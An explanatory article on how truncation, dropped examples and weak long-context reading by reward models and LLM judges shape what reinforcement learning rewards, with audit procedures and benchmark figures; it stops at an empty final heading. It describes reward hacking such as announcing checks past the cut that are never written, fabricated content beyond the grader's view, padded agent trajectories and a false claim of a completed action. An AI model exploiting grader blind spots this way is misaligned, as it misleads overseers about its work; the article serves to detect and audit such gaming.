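# How the limits of what a grader can read or see shape what AI training rewards

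## How a grader's limits become part of the reward

Developers finish training a large language model, the kind of system behind chat assistants and coding agents, by having it attempt tasks and scoring the attempts. The model being trained is called the policy. The grader, which may be a person, another model or a program, gives each output a score, called the reward. A training algorithm then adjusts the policy to make high-scoring kinds of output more likely.

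Graders often receive only part of an output. A grader may get a long report without its ending, or an hour of video as a few still frames. Engineers usually set these limits to save money and memory, but the limits also affect what the policy learns, because the reward is the training algorithm's only information about quality.

### How a policy learns from a grader

The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) divides it into three steps. First, developers train a language model to follow instructions. Next, they show people pairs of answers to the same prompt, record which answer each person prefers, and train a reward model to predict those choices. Finally, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm uses the scores to update the language model.

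A reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number, r, for a prompt and an answer. The common training method assumes that people prefer answer y₁ to answer y₂ with probability

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Two responses with equal scores each have an even chance of being preferred, and a response that leads by one point has about a 73% chance. Adding 10 to every score changes no prediction, because the predictions depend only on the differences between scores.

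Instead of training a reward model, developers can use an LLM judge. They give it instructions, the question and one or two answers, and it returns a grade or a verdict such as "A", "B" or "tie". A program can grade work with checkable results, such as mathematics and code. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) argues that human feedback, AI feedback and programmatic checks all compress a complex goal into a much simpler signal, and it lists restricted context windows as one cause of this compression.

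Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a popular algorithm for the last step. The policy writes several answers to one prompt, the grader scores them all, and answer i receives an "advantage":

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Suppose four answers score 8, 6, 6 and 4. The mean is 6 and the standard deviation is about 1.41, so the advantages are +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. The algorithm makes the first answer more likely and the last one less likely. If all four had scored 6, every advantage would be zero and the grader's scores would not change the policy. GRPO applies one advantage to a whole answer, so it reinforces every word of the 8-point answer equally, whether or not that word contributed to the score. A separate term, the KL penalty (named after a measure of distance between probability distributions), discourages the policy from drifting away from a frozen copy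 of the model it started as.

### The grader's view

Language models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Anthropic's *Glossary* puts a token at roughly 3.5 English characters for Claude models. The context window is all the text a model can refer to at one time, including its own response. For recent Claude models, it holds up to a million tokens, according to Anthropic's *Context windows*. A judge's instructions and reasoning take up part of the window, so the work under review can't fill all of it.

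Truncation means cutting an input to a fixed length before a model processes it. Hugging Face's *Models*, a lesson from a programming course, demonstrates it with BERT, an older language model that cannot process more than 512 tokens. With the limit set to five tokens, the sentence "I'm fine, thank you!" becomes "I'm" between a start marker and an end marker. Because the software puts the end marker back after the cut, the shortened input looks complete, and it doesn't show what text was removed.

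Write y for the policy's full output and v(y) for the grader's view, the part or version of it that reaches the grader. If g is the grader's scoring rule, then

reward(y) = g(v(y)).

When a grader sees the same thing in two outputs y and y′, so that v(y) = v(y′), the outputs earn the same reward, however much they differ elsewhere. (A random judge will give them the same distribution of rewards.) Several papers contain versions of this formula. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) defines an ordinary LLM judge as a function of only the item and the context supplied with it. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) develops a formal theory of evaluators who score what they observe rather than what happened. Its everyday example is a ChatGPT user who rates an answer without having seen the web pages behind it. According to *Preference-Based Reward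 Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026), a reward model that reads only the current observation cannot distinguish two situations that look alike now but have different histories.

Training therefore puts no direct pressure on differences outside the view. It does not follow that the unseen part stays as it was.

What a policy learns depends heavily on the starting model's habits. A policy that already ends its reports with a careful list of sources will tend to keep doing so, partly because the KL penalty discourages change. Starting habits matter even when the grader can check everything. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) describes experiments in which a policy earned half a point for each of two constraints its answer met. If the starting model met one constraint noticeably more often, the policy could end up learning only that one, while rewarding only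 answers that met both constraints could teach it both.

Training that improves the sourcing in the part a grader sees may also improve it in the rest, because the same network writes both. Padding can spread in the same way.

Competition is the more harmful influence. Economists described it long before language models existed, observing that people who are paid for only some of their tasks move effort away from the others. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a strong version of this in a model where a person values several attributes of the world, the reward covers only some of them, and all of them draw on shared resources. If optimisation settles at some point, every attribute left out of the reward is at its lowest possible value. Otherwise, lowering an omitted attribute slightly would free resources for a rewarded one and increase the reward, so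 optimisation would not have settled.

The paper's example is a recommendation feed with four valued attributes whose squares may sum to at most 100. The best balance is 5 of each, for a total of 20. If the reward counts only two attributes and the minimum for each attribute is zero, the optimum becomes about 7.07 of each rewarded attribute and none of the others, for a total of 14.1.

Real training runs stop well short of that endpoint, and the argument doesn't apply to an unseen quality that takes no effort to maintain. Wang and Huang (2026) give a less extreme version of the argument in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*. In their model, a policy divides a fixed amount of effort among several qualities, and a number λ between 0 and 1 expresses how far the evaluation, rather than the developers' real aims, drives its behaviour. A quality with true weight w that the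 evaluation covers with weight r has an effective weight of λr + (1 − λ)w, while an uncovered quality has only (1 − λ)w. Wang and Huang prove that uncovered qualities then get less effort than they should.

Suppose two qualities matter equally, each grows with the square root of the effort spent on it, λ is 0.8, and the evaluation covers only one of them, at its true weight. The ideal split of effort is 50–50, but the model puts about 96% into the covered quality and 4% into the other. These inputs are made up, and the theorem establishes only the direction of the shift. Nobody can determine λ from a network's design, so Wang and Huang propose estimating it by comparing behaviour with and without evaluation.

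### Three kinds of limit

With a hard cut, some material never reaches the grader. The simplest case is truncation, but evidence can also be missing because it was never in the text. You et al. mention files, database records and the results of running code, which an agent may have changed without its transcript showing the effects. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) has a fitting term, misspecified "scope", for a reward that measures the desired thing over a restricted domain. Differences in the missing material have no effect on the reward. A cut may also make the score for the remaining text unreliable. Developers normally train a reward model on its score at the final token only, and according to *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026), its scores at earlier points are noisy and do not track the quality of the partial answer.

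Short usable context is harder to notice than a hard cut, because an engineer who inspects the input will find nothing missing. The grader receives all of the material but uses it poorly. Anthropic warns that accuracy and recall fall as the number of tokens grows, an effect known as "context rot". In the formula, this loss occurs in g, whereas a hard cut occurs in v. The reward still depends on the neglected material, but weakly and irregularly. For example, an error on page 40 might lower the score in only one grading out of ten, so training still discourages the error, but with a noisier signal.

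Material can also reach the grader in too little detail. Small print blurs in a shrunken screenshot, and eight frames from a one-minute clip can miss whatever happened between them. Coarse scores have a similar effect. Annotators often rate answers from 1 to 5, but according to Lambert, the common practice is to reduce those ratings to "chosen" and "rejected". Other judges can only answer "A", "B" or "tie". An improvement too small to change the result earns no reward, even if the grader detects it.

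### An invented example: a report cut at 2,000 tokens

Suppose a policy writes reports of 5,000 tokens (about 17,500 characters) and a judge receives only the first 2,000 tokens (about 7,000 characters). Suppose also that the judge is not told the report's full length and that nothing in the text shows it was cut. A few edits to one such report illustrate how the formula works.

| Edit | The judge's 2,000 tokens | Reward |
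|---|---|---|
| Correct a wrong figure at token 900 | Change | Can change |
| Correct a wrong figure at token 3,400 | Stay the same | Cannot change |
| Replace everything after token 2,000 with nonsense | Stay the same | Cannot change |
| Delete everything after token 2,000 | Stay the same | Cannot change |
| Move the main finding from token 4,500 to the first page | Change | Can change |
| Add a preamble of 300 tokens at the start | Change: 300 tokens come in and 300 drop off the end | Can change |
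| Announce on the first page a check of the results in the last section, and never write it | Change | Can change |

The announcement deserves the most attention from an auditor because it can earn credit for work that supposedly comes after the cut, and the judge cannot tell that the work does not exist. A notice such as "text truncated" would change the deletion row, because the judge's view would then include the presence or absence of the notice.

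Suppose GRPO trains a model on four such reports, with the same scores as before: 8, 6, 6 and 4. The 8-point report has a fabricated table at token 4,000. The 4-point report has a dull opening and a careful appendix near its end. GRPO applies each report's advantage to all of its tokens, so this update makes the fabricated table more likely and the appendix less likely.

Over many updates these accidents tend to cancel. Let h be the first 2,000 tokens and t the rest. The advantage A depends on h and on the other reports' openings, never on t, so for a given opening the expected push on the ending is

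A · E[∇ log π(t | h)] = 0,

where π(t | h) is the policy's probability of writing that ending and ∇ is the gradient, the direction of change in the network's weights. The average is zero because the probabilities of all possible endings must always sum to one. This is "no direct pressure" in exact terms. What remains for the endings is random drift and the indirect influences: old habits, the spill-over from changes to the opening, and any budget the two parts share.

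The cancellation has one gap because standard GRPO averages each answer's update over its length, so a long ending weakens the update on every token. In a small calculation by Lambert, each token gets a gradient of 0.25 in a four-token answer and 0.14 in a seven-token answer with the same advantage. This averaging alone can change the length of the unread ending, even if the grader has no length bias (a tendency to score by length apart from quality).

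### Reading limits and output caps

A limit on what the grader reads is easy to confuse with a cap on what the policy may write. Training teams commonly impose such a cap to use their hardware efficiently. A policy that hits the cap stops mid-answer, before producing the marker that ends a finished text, and Lambert warns that reward models score these fragments unpredictably. He recommends scoring only the answers that reach the end marker and penalising the policy for the others.

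That penalty directly discourages overlong outputs, because the policy loses reward by running over and can learn to finish in time. A limit on how much the grader reads doesn't discourage length in this way. The policy keeps writing past the limit, and the eventual user receives the whole text, including the part that training doesn't score.

A model's context window can be much larger than the longest response it can write. Anthropic lists a context window of one million tokens and a maximum output of 128,000 tokens per request for both Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. A judge built on either model would have room for any single response from the other, but it might not have room for an agent's full trajectory, which includes many responses and tool results.

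Both limits can operate in the same training run. If the invented example also had an output cap of 4,000 tokens, the policy would have an incentive to finish its reports within the cap, but the judge still wouldn't read anything after token 2,000. Shorter reports would therefore reflect the cap and wouldn't be evidence about the judge. A "truncated" log entry could refer to either limit, so the auditor has to check whether the generator stopped before completing the answer or the grader's software shortened a finished one.

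## Trace what actually reaches the grader

A grader's input passes through several pieces of software, and each may have its own length limit. Tracing one very long example through the real grading code is a more reliable way to find these limits than reading the configuration files, because it is easy to miss a default that nobody chose when reading them.

1. Build an example longer than anything the system normally handles. Put a different nonsense word at the start and end of every part, and at regular intervals in between. The parts are the task prompt, each source document, the response, each step of an agent's trajectory and each tool output.
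2. Grade the example with the production code. Capture the tokens at the last point before they enter the judge or reward model, and turn them back into text. Text captured any earlier can still lose its ending to a tokeniser or a server.
3. Search for the nonsense words. For each missing word, find the code that removed it. Record whether the cut falls at the start, middle or end, and whether it leaves any notice in the text or the logs.
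4. Find out what the code does with overlong items. It may shorten them, reject them with an error, or drop them.
5. Repeat with shorter examples until every word arrives. The longest example that arrives whole gives the real limit.

Finding a nonsense word in the captured text proves only that the material reached the judge. Measuring whether the judge can use the material at that length requires a separate test.

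### Where the cuts fall

verl, an open-source library for reinforcement learning on language models, stops with an error by default when a task prompt is too long. The default limit is 512 tokens, according to verl's *Config Explanation*, updated in October 2026. An engineer can avoid the error by setting verl to cut the prompt on the left, on the right or in the middle, but verl then removes text without raising an error. A grader that reads the same shortened prompt may not see the user's last few requirements, and then it has no grounds for penalising a response that ignores them.

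Cuts at the start of the prompt are less common but can do more damage, because grading instructions usually come first. vLLM is a popular program for running language models on a server. According to an answer on its forum, its truncation setting keeps only the last tokens of a prompt and has no built-in option to keep the first ones. A judge model running on vLLM with this setting could receive the whole response but only part of the grading instructions.

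Missing source documents cause a different kind of error. A judge that checks a summary against only the first half of a document can't distinguish an invented claim from one the policy took from the second half. If the judge marks both as unsupported, training discourages the policy from using the later pages. One dispute over this kind of grading concerns truncated stories from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension test.

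Most training libraries shorten a long response by cutting off its end. In *Remove truncation_mode from DPO*, TRL developer albertvillanova (2026) proposed in March 2026 making this the only option for direct preference optimization (DPO) in TRL, Hugging Face's library for training models on feedback. DPO trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Another maintainer checked five other libraries and found that keeping the end of a text is rarely the default, and that one of them, OpenRLHF, replaces the last remaining token with an end marker after the cut. torchtune, a PyTorch library, can do this too. The marker makes a cut response look finished, as the shortened BERT sentence did.

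Leaving out the end marker also causes trouble because many reward models produce their score at that token. Interconnects' *A case study in reproducibility of evaluation with RewardBench* describes a tokeniser that cut off the final tokens of long responses and didn't add the marker, even though the developers had set it to add one. Two of the five responses in the batch the article prints have no end marker, so the software has no proper place to read their scores. In response, the developers turned off truncation in their tool.

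Truncation can remove any part of an agent's trajectory. Cutting the start removes the user's request and the agent's early actions, and cutting the end removes the final answer. Cutting the middle leaves the judge with a request and a confident conclusion, but little of the work that should support it.

Tool outputs may be truncated before they enter the trajectory. verl's *训练配置参数与指标说明*, a Chinese-language guide to the library's settings, lists a default maximum length of 256 for a tool response, with longer responses cut in the middle. The guide gives no unit, so a team has to check whether the software counts tokens or characters. The limit applies while the agent is working, so the policy and the judge both miss the removed text. If a long test log reports its only failure halfway down, neither will see it, even if the judge has a larger context window.

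### Dropped examples

When software drops examples that are too long, every input that reaches the model is complete, so the auditor can't detect the loss with the nonsense words. The auditor has to count examples before and after each stage.

In August 2026, Hugging Face's *Reward Modeling* still listed a default limit of 1,024 tokens for TRL's reward model trainer. If the prompt and either response together exceed the limit, the trainer removes the whole preference pair. Setting the limit to "None" turns the filter off. The trainer's documented metrics include the loss, the accuracy and the number of tokens processed, but not the number of removed pairs. Hugging Face listed no default limit for version 0.8.6, but the April 2025 documentation already had 1,024. A team that upgraded between those versions without setting its own limit may have changed its training data without noticing.

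Because one long response is enough to remove a pair, the loss is larger than the share of long responses suggests. If 20% of responses exceed the limit and the two lengths in a pair are independent, 1 − 0.8² = 36% of the pairs disappear. (The figure is closer to 20% if long responses tend to occur together.)

The trained reward model will still score a 5,000-token report, even though it was never trained on one. Its training data may contain few examples of faults that are typical of long texts, such as an ending that contradicts the opening, and its scores for long texts are extrapolated from short ones. That extrapolation may be good, but a test set that went through the same filter can't measure how good it is.

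EasyDeL's *reward config* has the same 1,024-token default and the same filter. verl, which mostly uses finished reward models rather than training them, doesn't filter overlong task prompts unless the user asks for it, and it sets no maximum length for the reward model's input. The reward model's own context window still applies, so the model may not receive the whole text.

Cerebras' *Truncation of Sequences* describes truncation as a way to keep overlong fine-tuning examples instead of skipping them. By default, Cerebras' software shortens the prompt first to protect the response. That makes sense for a chat assistant, which is learning to write the response. But when a team fine-tunes an LLM judge, the prompt contains the work under review and the response is the verdict. The default would therefore train the judge to give full verdicts on work that is partly missing.

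The TRL maintainers have discussed adding a "drop" mode for DPO, and one of them thinks dropping overlong examples makes more sense than cutting them. Dropping avoids training a model on incomplete text, but it also narrows the range of lengths the model trains on, so a team that chooses it should know where that range ends.

During reinforcement learning, how the code handles an overlong response can reverse the direction of training. Suppose four responses in a GRPO group deserve 8, 6, 6 and 4, as in the earlier example, and the best one is too long to grade. If the code leaves it out, the other three get advantages of +0.71, +0.71 and −1.41, and the policy learns nothing from its best attempt. If the code gives it a score of 0, its advantage is −1.63 and training discourages it, while the two middle responses get +0.82 each and the worst gets 0.

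### Does cutting the training data do any harm?

In *Shallow Preference Signals*, Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025) trained small reward models on deliberately shortened responses. They took pairs of responses from the Skywork preference dataset and kept only the first part of each response. They then tested the models on full-length responses from RewardBench, a benchmark that measures how often a reward model gives the better of two responses the higher score.

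| Share of each training response kept | Overall | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 75.85% | 80.7% | 70.4% | 82.2% | 70.4% |
| 50% | 75.88% | 73.2% | 71.1% | 80.7% | 77.7% |
| 40% | 76.35% | 70.4% | 69.7% | 79.5% | 81.0% |
| 33% | 70.00% | 58.7% | 67.8% | 81.6% | 70.6% |
| 25% | 69.92% | 59.8% | 67.3% | 80.3% | 74.5% |

Throwing away 60% of every response appears harmless on the overall scores. One explanation is that openings carry most of the useful information. In an example from Qi and colleagues, two responses say which of 9.9 and 9.11 is larger, and each gives its answer in the first sentence. The pattern is unlikely to be a quirk of machine-written text, because it also held for responses written by people. A reward model trained on those scored 70.1% with full responses, 69.9% with 40% of each response and 67.1% with 25%.

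But the scores would be the same if the preference data and the benchmark rewarded little besides a good opening. Qi and colleagues take this possibility seriously, and describe training on truncated data as "shallow alignment", which improves the metrics but may move a model further from what people value.

There is some reason for caution about the flat overall score at 40%, because it combines a Chat score ten points lower than with full responses and a Reasoning score almost eleven points higher. On another dataset, RLHFlow, the Reasoning score rose from 59.8% to 83.7% when the researchers removed half of each response. It would be odd for the second half of an answer to be that harmful in itself. The model trained on full text may have picked up a misleading cue, or results may vary a good deal between training runs. On a third dataset, UltraFeedback, the overall score fell from 73.9%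 to 71.9% at 40%.

The result is also a poor guide to the limits in production systems. Qi and colleagues cut every response by the same proportion, so the longer response in a pair stayed longer. A fixed limit of 1,024 tokens would leave short responses intact and remove most of a long one, and it could make two very different responses equal in length. The writers of these responses also hadn't been trained against a grader that saw only part of each response, and their openings were a fair sample of the rest. A policy trained against such a grader has no particular reason to keep its openings representative.

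Testing on pairs of responses that differ only after the cut would help decide between the two explanations. If a reward model trained on truncated responses is given these pairs in full and does no better than chance, it has learned to judge openings, regardless of its RewardBench score.

### A token budget

An auditor who knows a grader's limits can work out how often they matter. Mintlify's *reducing memory* recommends that TRL users plot the lengths in a dataset before choosing a limit, and the same plot works for grading.

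Take a judge with a context window of 32,768 tokens. Its rubric uses 2,500, the source document uses 6,000, and the team reserves 2,000 for the judge's reply. The work under review can then have

32,768 − 2,500 − 6,000 − 2,000 = 22,268 tokens.

If the judge compares two candidates, each gets half of that, or 11,134 tokens. The lengths below are invented, and the last two columns give the share of each trajectory that reaches the judge.

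| Trajectory length (tokens) | Share of trajectories | Graded alone | Compared in pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 30% | All | All |
| 9,000 | 30% | All | All |
| 15,000 | 20% | All | 74% |
| 30,000 | 15% | 74% | 37% |
| 60,000 | 5% | 37% | 19% |

When the judge grades trajectories one at a time, it sees only part of the evidence for 20% of them. The 20% figure understates the effect on GRPO training, because each trajectory's advantage depends on the scores of its whole group. If groups contain four independent trajectories, 59% of groups (1 − 0.8⁴) include at least one that the judge couldn't read in full.

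The problem is worse in pairwise comparison, where the limit affects 40% of trajectories and 64% of comparisons (1 − 0.6²) involve at least one incomplete candidate. The code could give a short candidate's unused space to a long one, which would reduce the share of affected comparisons to 52%.

Source documents vary in length, so an average budget can mislead. A 10,500-token source leaves only 8,884 tokens for each candidate, so the 9,000-token trajectories no longer fit, and the share of comparisons with missing evidence rises to 91%. It is safer to calculate the budget for each task with the judge's own tokeniser, because the policy's tokeniser may split the same text into a different number of tokens.

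Real agents can produce much longer records than these. In *SWE-RM*, Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to judge coding agents, which fix software bugs over many steps. They collected 32 attempts at each of 500 tasks, or 16,000 trajectories. Only 0.5% of these fit into a 16,000-token window, and 12.5% fit into 32,000 tokens, the limit of three earlier reward models the paper lists. A 64,000-token window was enough for 88.3%, and a 128,000-token window for 99.5%.

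Trajectories that didn't fit in the reward model's context window got no score, so correct solutions that were too long could not be selected. When the reward model picked one attempt per task, the chosen attempts solved 67.4% of the tasks with a 32,000-token window and 74.4% with a 256,000-token window. Shum and colleagues attribute the improvement to the larger window allowing more trajectories to be scored. That may not be the whole explanation, since going from 128,000 to 256,000 tokens added only about 80 trajectories but raised the number of solved tasks by seven.

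### What to log on every grading call

Someone who questions a reward six months later should be able to reconstruct exactly what the grader read. For each call, that requires:

- the exact input tokens, or a reference to a stored copy, along with the versions of the grader, tokeniser and prompt template;
- the length of every part before and after preparation, including each source document and tool output, and the position of any cut;
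- the reason the policy stopped writing, such as its output cap;
- the origin of the end marker, which may come from the policy or from the software that made the cut;
- the treatment of overlong input, with a separate code for "no score" so that nobody mistakes it for a score of 0;
- the reason the judge stopped writing, because a judge that uses up its 2,000 tokens may never reach a verdict.

Reward-model training needs a log entry for each filter that records how many pairs it removed and how long they were. During reinforcement learning, the most useful figure to plot is the share of rewards based on partial evidence, broken down by task type. If that share rises from week to week, the policy's outputs are outgrowing the grader's limit.

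## Measure how much of a long input the grader can use

A grader's usable context, the length over which it judges reliably, can be much shorter than its context window. To measure it, a team has to give the grader work with known faults.

Models lose accuracy on long inputs even when they only have to look something up. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) compares how 26 models answered questions about documents at 32,000 and 128,000 tokens. All 26 were less accurate at the longer length, and three Llama models lost more than 25 percentage points. Most models also invented more answers about things the documents never mentioned. A grader that does this could credit a report with a check that isn't in it.

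Models show a similar pattern when they look for errors. In *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (2026), they searched financial documents for mistakes. Their F1 score, which combines the share of errors found with the share of reported errors that were real, was about 58% for short stock research reports and below 10% for bond prospectuses. Length may not explain the whole gap, because the two kinds of document differ in other ways too. The models scored 50% on regulatory documents, probably because they had seen similar regulations in training.

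Fitting the whole input into a grader's context window helps but doesn't ensure accurate grading. The code judges in *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (2026) were more accurate when the whole prompt fitted than when software truncated it. Even when it fitted, most of the judges were much less accurate than the best one.

To isolate the effect of length, an auditor has to change the length while keeping the task and the fault the same. The auditor also needs a measure that a judge can't inflate by flagging everything.

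### Grade the clean original too

Most tests of a judge report its recall, the share of faulty items it flags. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, showed that recall can be very misleading. The study simulated a customer-support desk where a scripted agent handles refund requests correctly. To create faulty runs, a program changed one step of a correct run and replayed the rest. This produced six types of fault, such as paying a refund without checking eligibility. The test set had 300 faulty runs and 100 clean ones.

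Four of the six fault types left the agent's final reply unchanged. Mohammadi gave a 14-billion-parameter judge only the customer's request and that reply, so nothing in its input could reveal these faults. Its recall on them was still 34% to 76%, depending on the type.

It did this by also flagging many clean replies, at a rate that varied with the kind of case. Suppose a tester plants one hidden fault in each of the 100 clean runs. The judge gives each run the same verdict as before because its input hasn't changed.

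| Kind of case | Clean runs flagged | Same runs flagged with a hidden fault | Apparent recall | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-price refund | 13 of 17 | 13 of 17 | 76% | 0 |
| Refund with a restocking fee | 10 of 17 | 10 of 17 | 59% | 0 |
| Order already refunded | 10 of 16 | 10 of 16 | 63% | 0 |
| Other cases that the agent must escalate | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 0% | 0 |
| All cases | 33 of 100 | 33 of 100 | 33% | 0 |

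A tester who planted the fault only in full-price refunds would report 76% recall for a judge that had detected nothing.

Paired discrimination corrects for this:

Δ = share of faulty runs flagged − share of their clean originals flagged.

Δ is 1 for a judge that catches every fault and never raises a false alarm, and 0 for a judge whose verdicts don't depend on the fault, whatever its recall.

Each faulty run needs to be compared with its own original, because subtracting the overall false-alarm rate from the overall recall doesn't account for differences in the mix of cases. Across all six fault types, the judge that read only replies flagged 61% of faulty runs and 33% of clean ones, a gap of 28 points, but its paired discrimination was only 0.16. The faulty runs included more of the cases that this judge tends to flag anyway.

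The same measure also identifies judges that flag almost everything. A judge with 8 billion parameters flagged 397 of the 400 runs, which gave it 99% recall and a Δ of −0.01.

Recall can also change when the judge's ability to detect faults has not. Mohammadi reran the reply-only test two months later, on a newer version of the model-serving software. Recall on the hidden faults fell to between 20% and 26%, and Δ was zero both times. A team that tracked only recall would have concluded that its judge had become much worse.

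Results were very different when the 14-billion-parameter model received every step and an instruction to check each one. It flagged all 200 of the faults that the replies had hidden and none of the 100 clean runs, for a Δ of 1.00. (A hundred clean runs is a small sample, and the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 3.6%. If only 5% of real runs were faulty, about 45% of the judge's flags would then be false.)

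This judge had both more evidence and a different instruction, so Mohammadi tested the two changes separately. Without the steps, the instruction to check them couldn't help the judge detect hidden faults. When the judge had the steps but was told to judge only the reply, Δ was 0.69. The judge needed the steps to detect any of these faults, and the instruction to check them helped it detect the rest.

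The judge still missed most invented promises. In one run, the reply ended by falsely telling the customer that the agent had cancelled a subscription. The judge went through all six steps, confirmed that they followed the procedure and passed the run with a stated confidence of 92%. The test included four such invented sentences. The judge caught one every time and the other three only once in 42 runs. The inputs were short, so a length limit can't explain the misses. A majority vote over three samples didn't help, because all three usually missed the same sentence.

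### Run a length sweep

The same comparison works at any length. A basic sweep has six steps.

1. Collect about 50 short pieces of work that people have checked carefully.
2. Make a faulty copy of each one by changing a single thing, and record the change.
3. Lengthen the clean and faulty copies with identical surrounding material, for example to 4,000, 8,000, 16,000, 32,000, 64,000 and 128,000 tokens.
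4. Make three versions at each length, with the fault near the start, in the middle and near the end.
5. Grade every copy with the production prompt, and count unreadable verdicts separately.
6. Calculate Δ for each length and position.

Fifty pieces at six lengths and three positions make 900 pairs, or 1,800 grading calls, but each combination of length and position has only 50 pairs. If a judge flags 60% of the faulty copies and 10% of the clean ones, the margin of error on its Δ of 0.50 is about 0.16. With 150 pairs, it is about 0.09. A sweep of this size can detect a collapse in Δ, but detecting a five-point decline takes a much larger sample.

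Adding faults to good work is an easy way to get reliable labels. *BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) drops sentences, changes numbers or repeats material in a text, so the original is better by construction and nobody has to label the pair. It also describes nine edits for agent trajectories, including changing an argument in a tool call, removing an intermediate step, ending the run halfway and adding redundant steps. The method is more useful than the paper's scores, which come from one small judge and ten reference texts per language.

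The kind of text used to lengthen a test affects how well the grader does. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), giving a judge the source of the text under review raised its recall by 32 points, and mixing that source with ten irrelevant documents reduced that gain by only 2 to 5 points. A plausible but wrong document of the same length raised false positives by more than two-thirds. Padding a test with obviously irrelevant text could therefore make a judge look better than it is. Old drafts, similar reports and real tool logs are more realistic padding.

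A long document contains many things a judge could flag, so some flags on faulty copies will be unrelated to the planted fault. Requiring the judge to give a reason helps. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) tests whether judges notice that a cited clause is no longer in force. A judge earns credit only if it names the replaced clause and says that it is no longer in force, and the score subtracts its false alarms on matched correct answers.

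Locating an error is harder than noticing that something is wrong. For *TRAIL*, Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues (2025) collected 148 records of agents at work, in which human annotators marked 841 errors. Some records were longer than the context windows of the models they tested, and the best model scored 11% on naming and locating the errors together. Training may need only a correct score, but a correct location is good evidence that the judge found the planted fault.

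Planted faults can also be easier to catch than natural ones. Mohammadi let a language model run the support desk for 60 cases, and a rule checker found 13 faulty runs, all of which stopped too early. The judge that checked each step flagged 6 of these 13, compared with 44 of the 50 early stops that Mohammadi had planted. Tests with planted faults are therefore likely to overestimate the usable context, and a team should add faults from its own logs once it has some.

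### Long documents

*LongRM* (Tang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) introduced Long-RewardBench, which tests whether a judge can choose the better answer to a question about a long text. In the main format, the judge receives the question, the text and two answers, so random guessing would score 50%.

In their first experiment, Tang and colleagues tested four judges on questions about a single document and on synthetic reasoning problems. The inputs were grouped into seven length intervals up to 128,000 tokens, with 150 items in each. Below 1,000 tokens, the best judge was almost 100% accurate on the document questions. At 4,000 tokens, all four were below 50%, and none recovered steadily at greater lengths. Models with 70 billion parameters did only slightly better than one with 8 billion.

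Guessing can't explain these results, because a guessing judge would get about half of the items right. One of the 70-billion-parameter models scored 0% on the reasoning problems at 128,000 tokens. The benchmark awards a point only when the judge picks the correct answer, so a verdict that the software can't read counts as a mistake:

score = share of readable verdicts × accuracy on those verdicts.

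A judge can score 45% by guessing on 90% of the items and producing unreadable output on the rest, or by giving a readable verdict on only half of the items and being right on 90% of those. The two problems need different fixes, so the sweep should count unreadable verdicts separately.

Tang and colleagues found many outputs that did not follow the required format. In other cases the explanation contradicted the verdict, as when a judge argued for one answer and then chose the other. They think the judges could evaluate the answers but lost track of their instructions. The gains from extra training support that view. One 8-billion-parameter model's average across the long inputs rose from 38% to 62%.

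The collapse at 4,000 tokens doesn't occur on every kind of task. When Tang and colleagues tested judges on all seven of the benchmark's task types, Llama-3.3-70B scored 75% at 4,000 tokens and didn't fall below 50% until 16,000. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored higher at 128,000 tokens (81%) than at 4,000 (58%), but the mix of tasks also changed with length. Safety and summarisation tasks make up 60% of the benchmark's items at 4,000 tokens. At 128,000, there are no safety tasks, and 45% of the items are questions about a single document. The labels are also somewhat noisy, because many come from automatic measures such as word overlap with a reference summary.

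### Long agent trajectories

In Long-RewardBench, the source text is long and the answers are usually much shorter. When a judge compares two agents, it is grading their trajectories, so it has to read both.

*Aligning Agents via Planning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) introduced Plan-RewardBench, a benchmark of 1,171 pairs of agent trajectories. The agents had to plan tasks, recover from tool errors, refuse unsafe requests or recognise that their tools were no use. The best judge chose the better trajectory 70% of the time.

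Accuracy was fairly stable below 4,000 tokens and dropped sharply above 32,000, where several judges did worse than chance. It fell most steeply for LLM judges that compared two trajectories in one input, and more gradually for reward models that scored one trajectory at a time. Wang and colleagues think the comparison judges lose more accuracy because a second full trajectory doubles the amount to read.

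There is little evidence above 32,000 tokens. The average trajectory length in each category ranged from about 1,200 to 6,600 tokens, including tool descriptions, and the longest trajectory was 29,622 tokens. Even with both trajectories in one input, only some of the longest pairs could have exceeded 32,000 tokens.

Sorting the pairs by number of turns gives a different ranking. In conversations of 31 turns or more, the LLM judges averaged 66% and the reward models 52%. The gap was three points in conversations of five turns or fewer. The token result alone isn't enough reason for a team to switch from comparisons to single scores, but the team can test both methods on its own trajectories.

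Some of the judges' mistakes depended on where in the trajectory the evidence appeared. When a user changed a request partway through, weak judges often preferred the agent that completed the original plan. Judges also often failed to penalise a safety violation at the end of a long series of helpful turns. A sweep should therefore include a changed request in the middle and a serious fault in the last step.

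When a question needed no tools, judges also often preferred an agent that made unnecessary tool calls over one that answered directly, as if more activity meant more help. Wang and colleagues call this "effort bias" and warn that agents could exploit it by padding their trajectories.

A longer context window wouldn't fix this, because the trajectories in that category averaged less than 1,400 tokens. The judges could read the extra calls but valued them wrongly. KC's edit that adds redundant steps tests for this error directly. If the judge scores the padded copy higher than the original, training will reward the padding.

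### Newer judges hold up better

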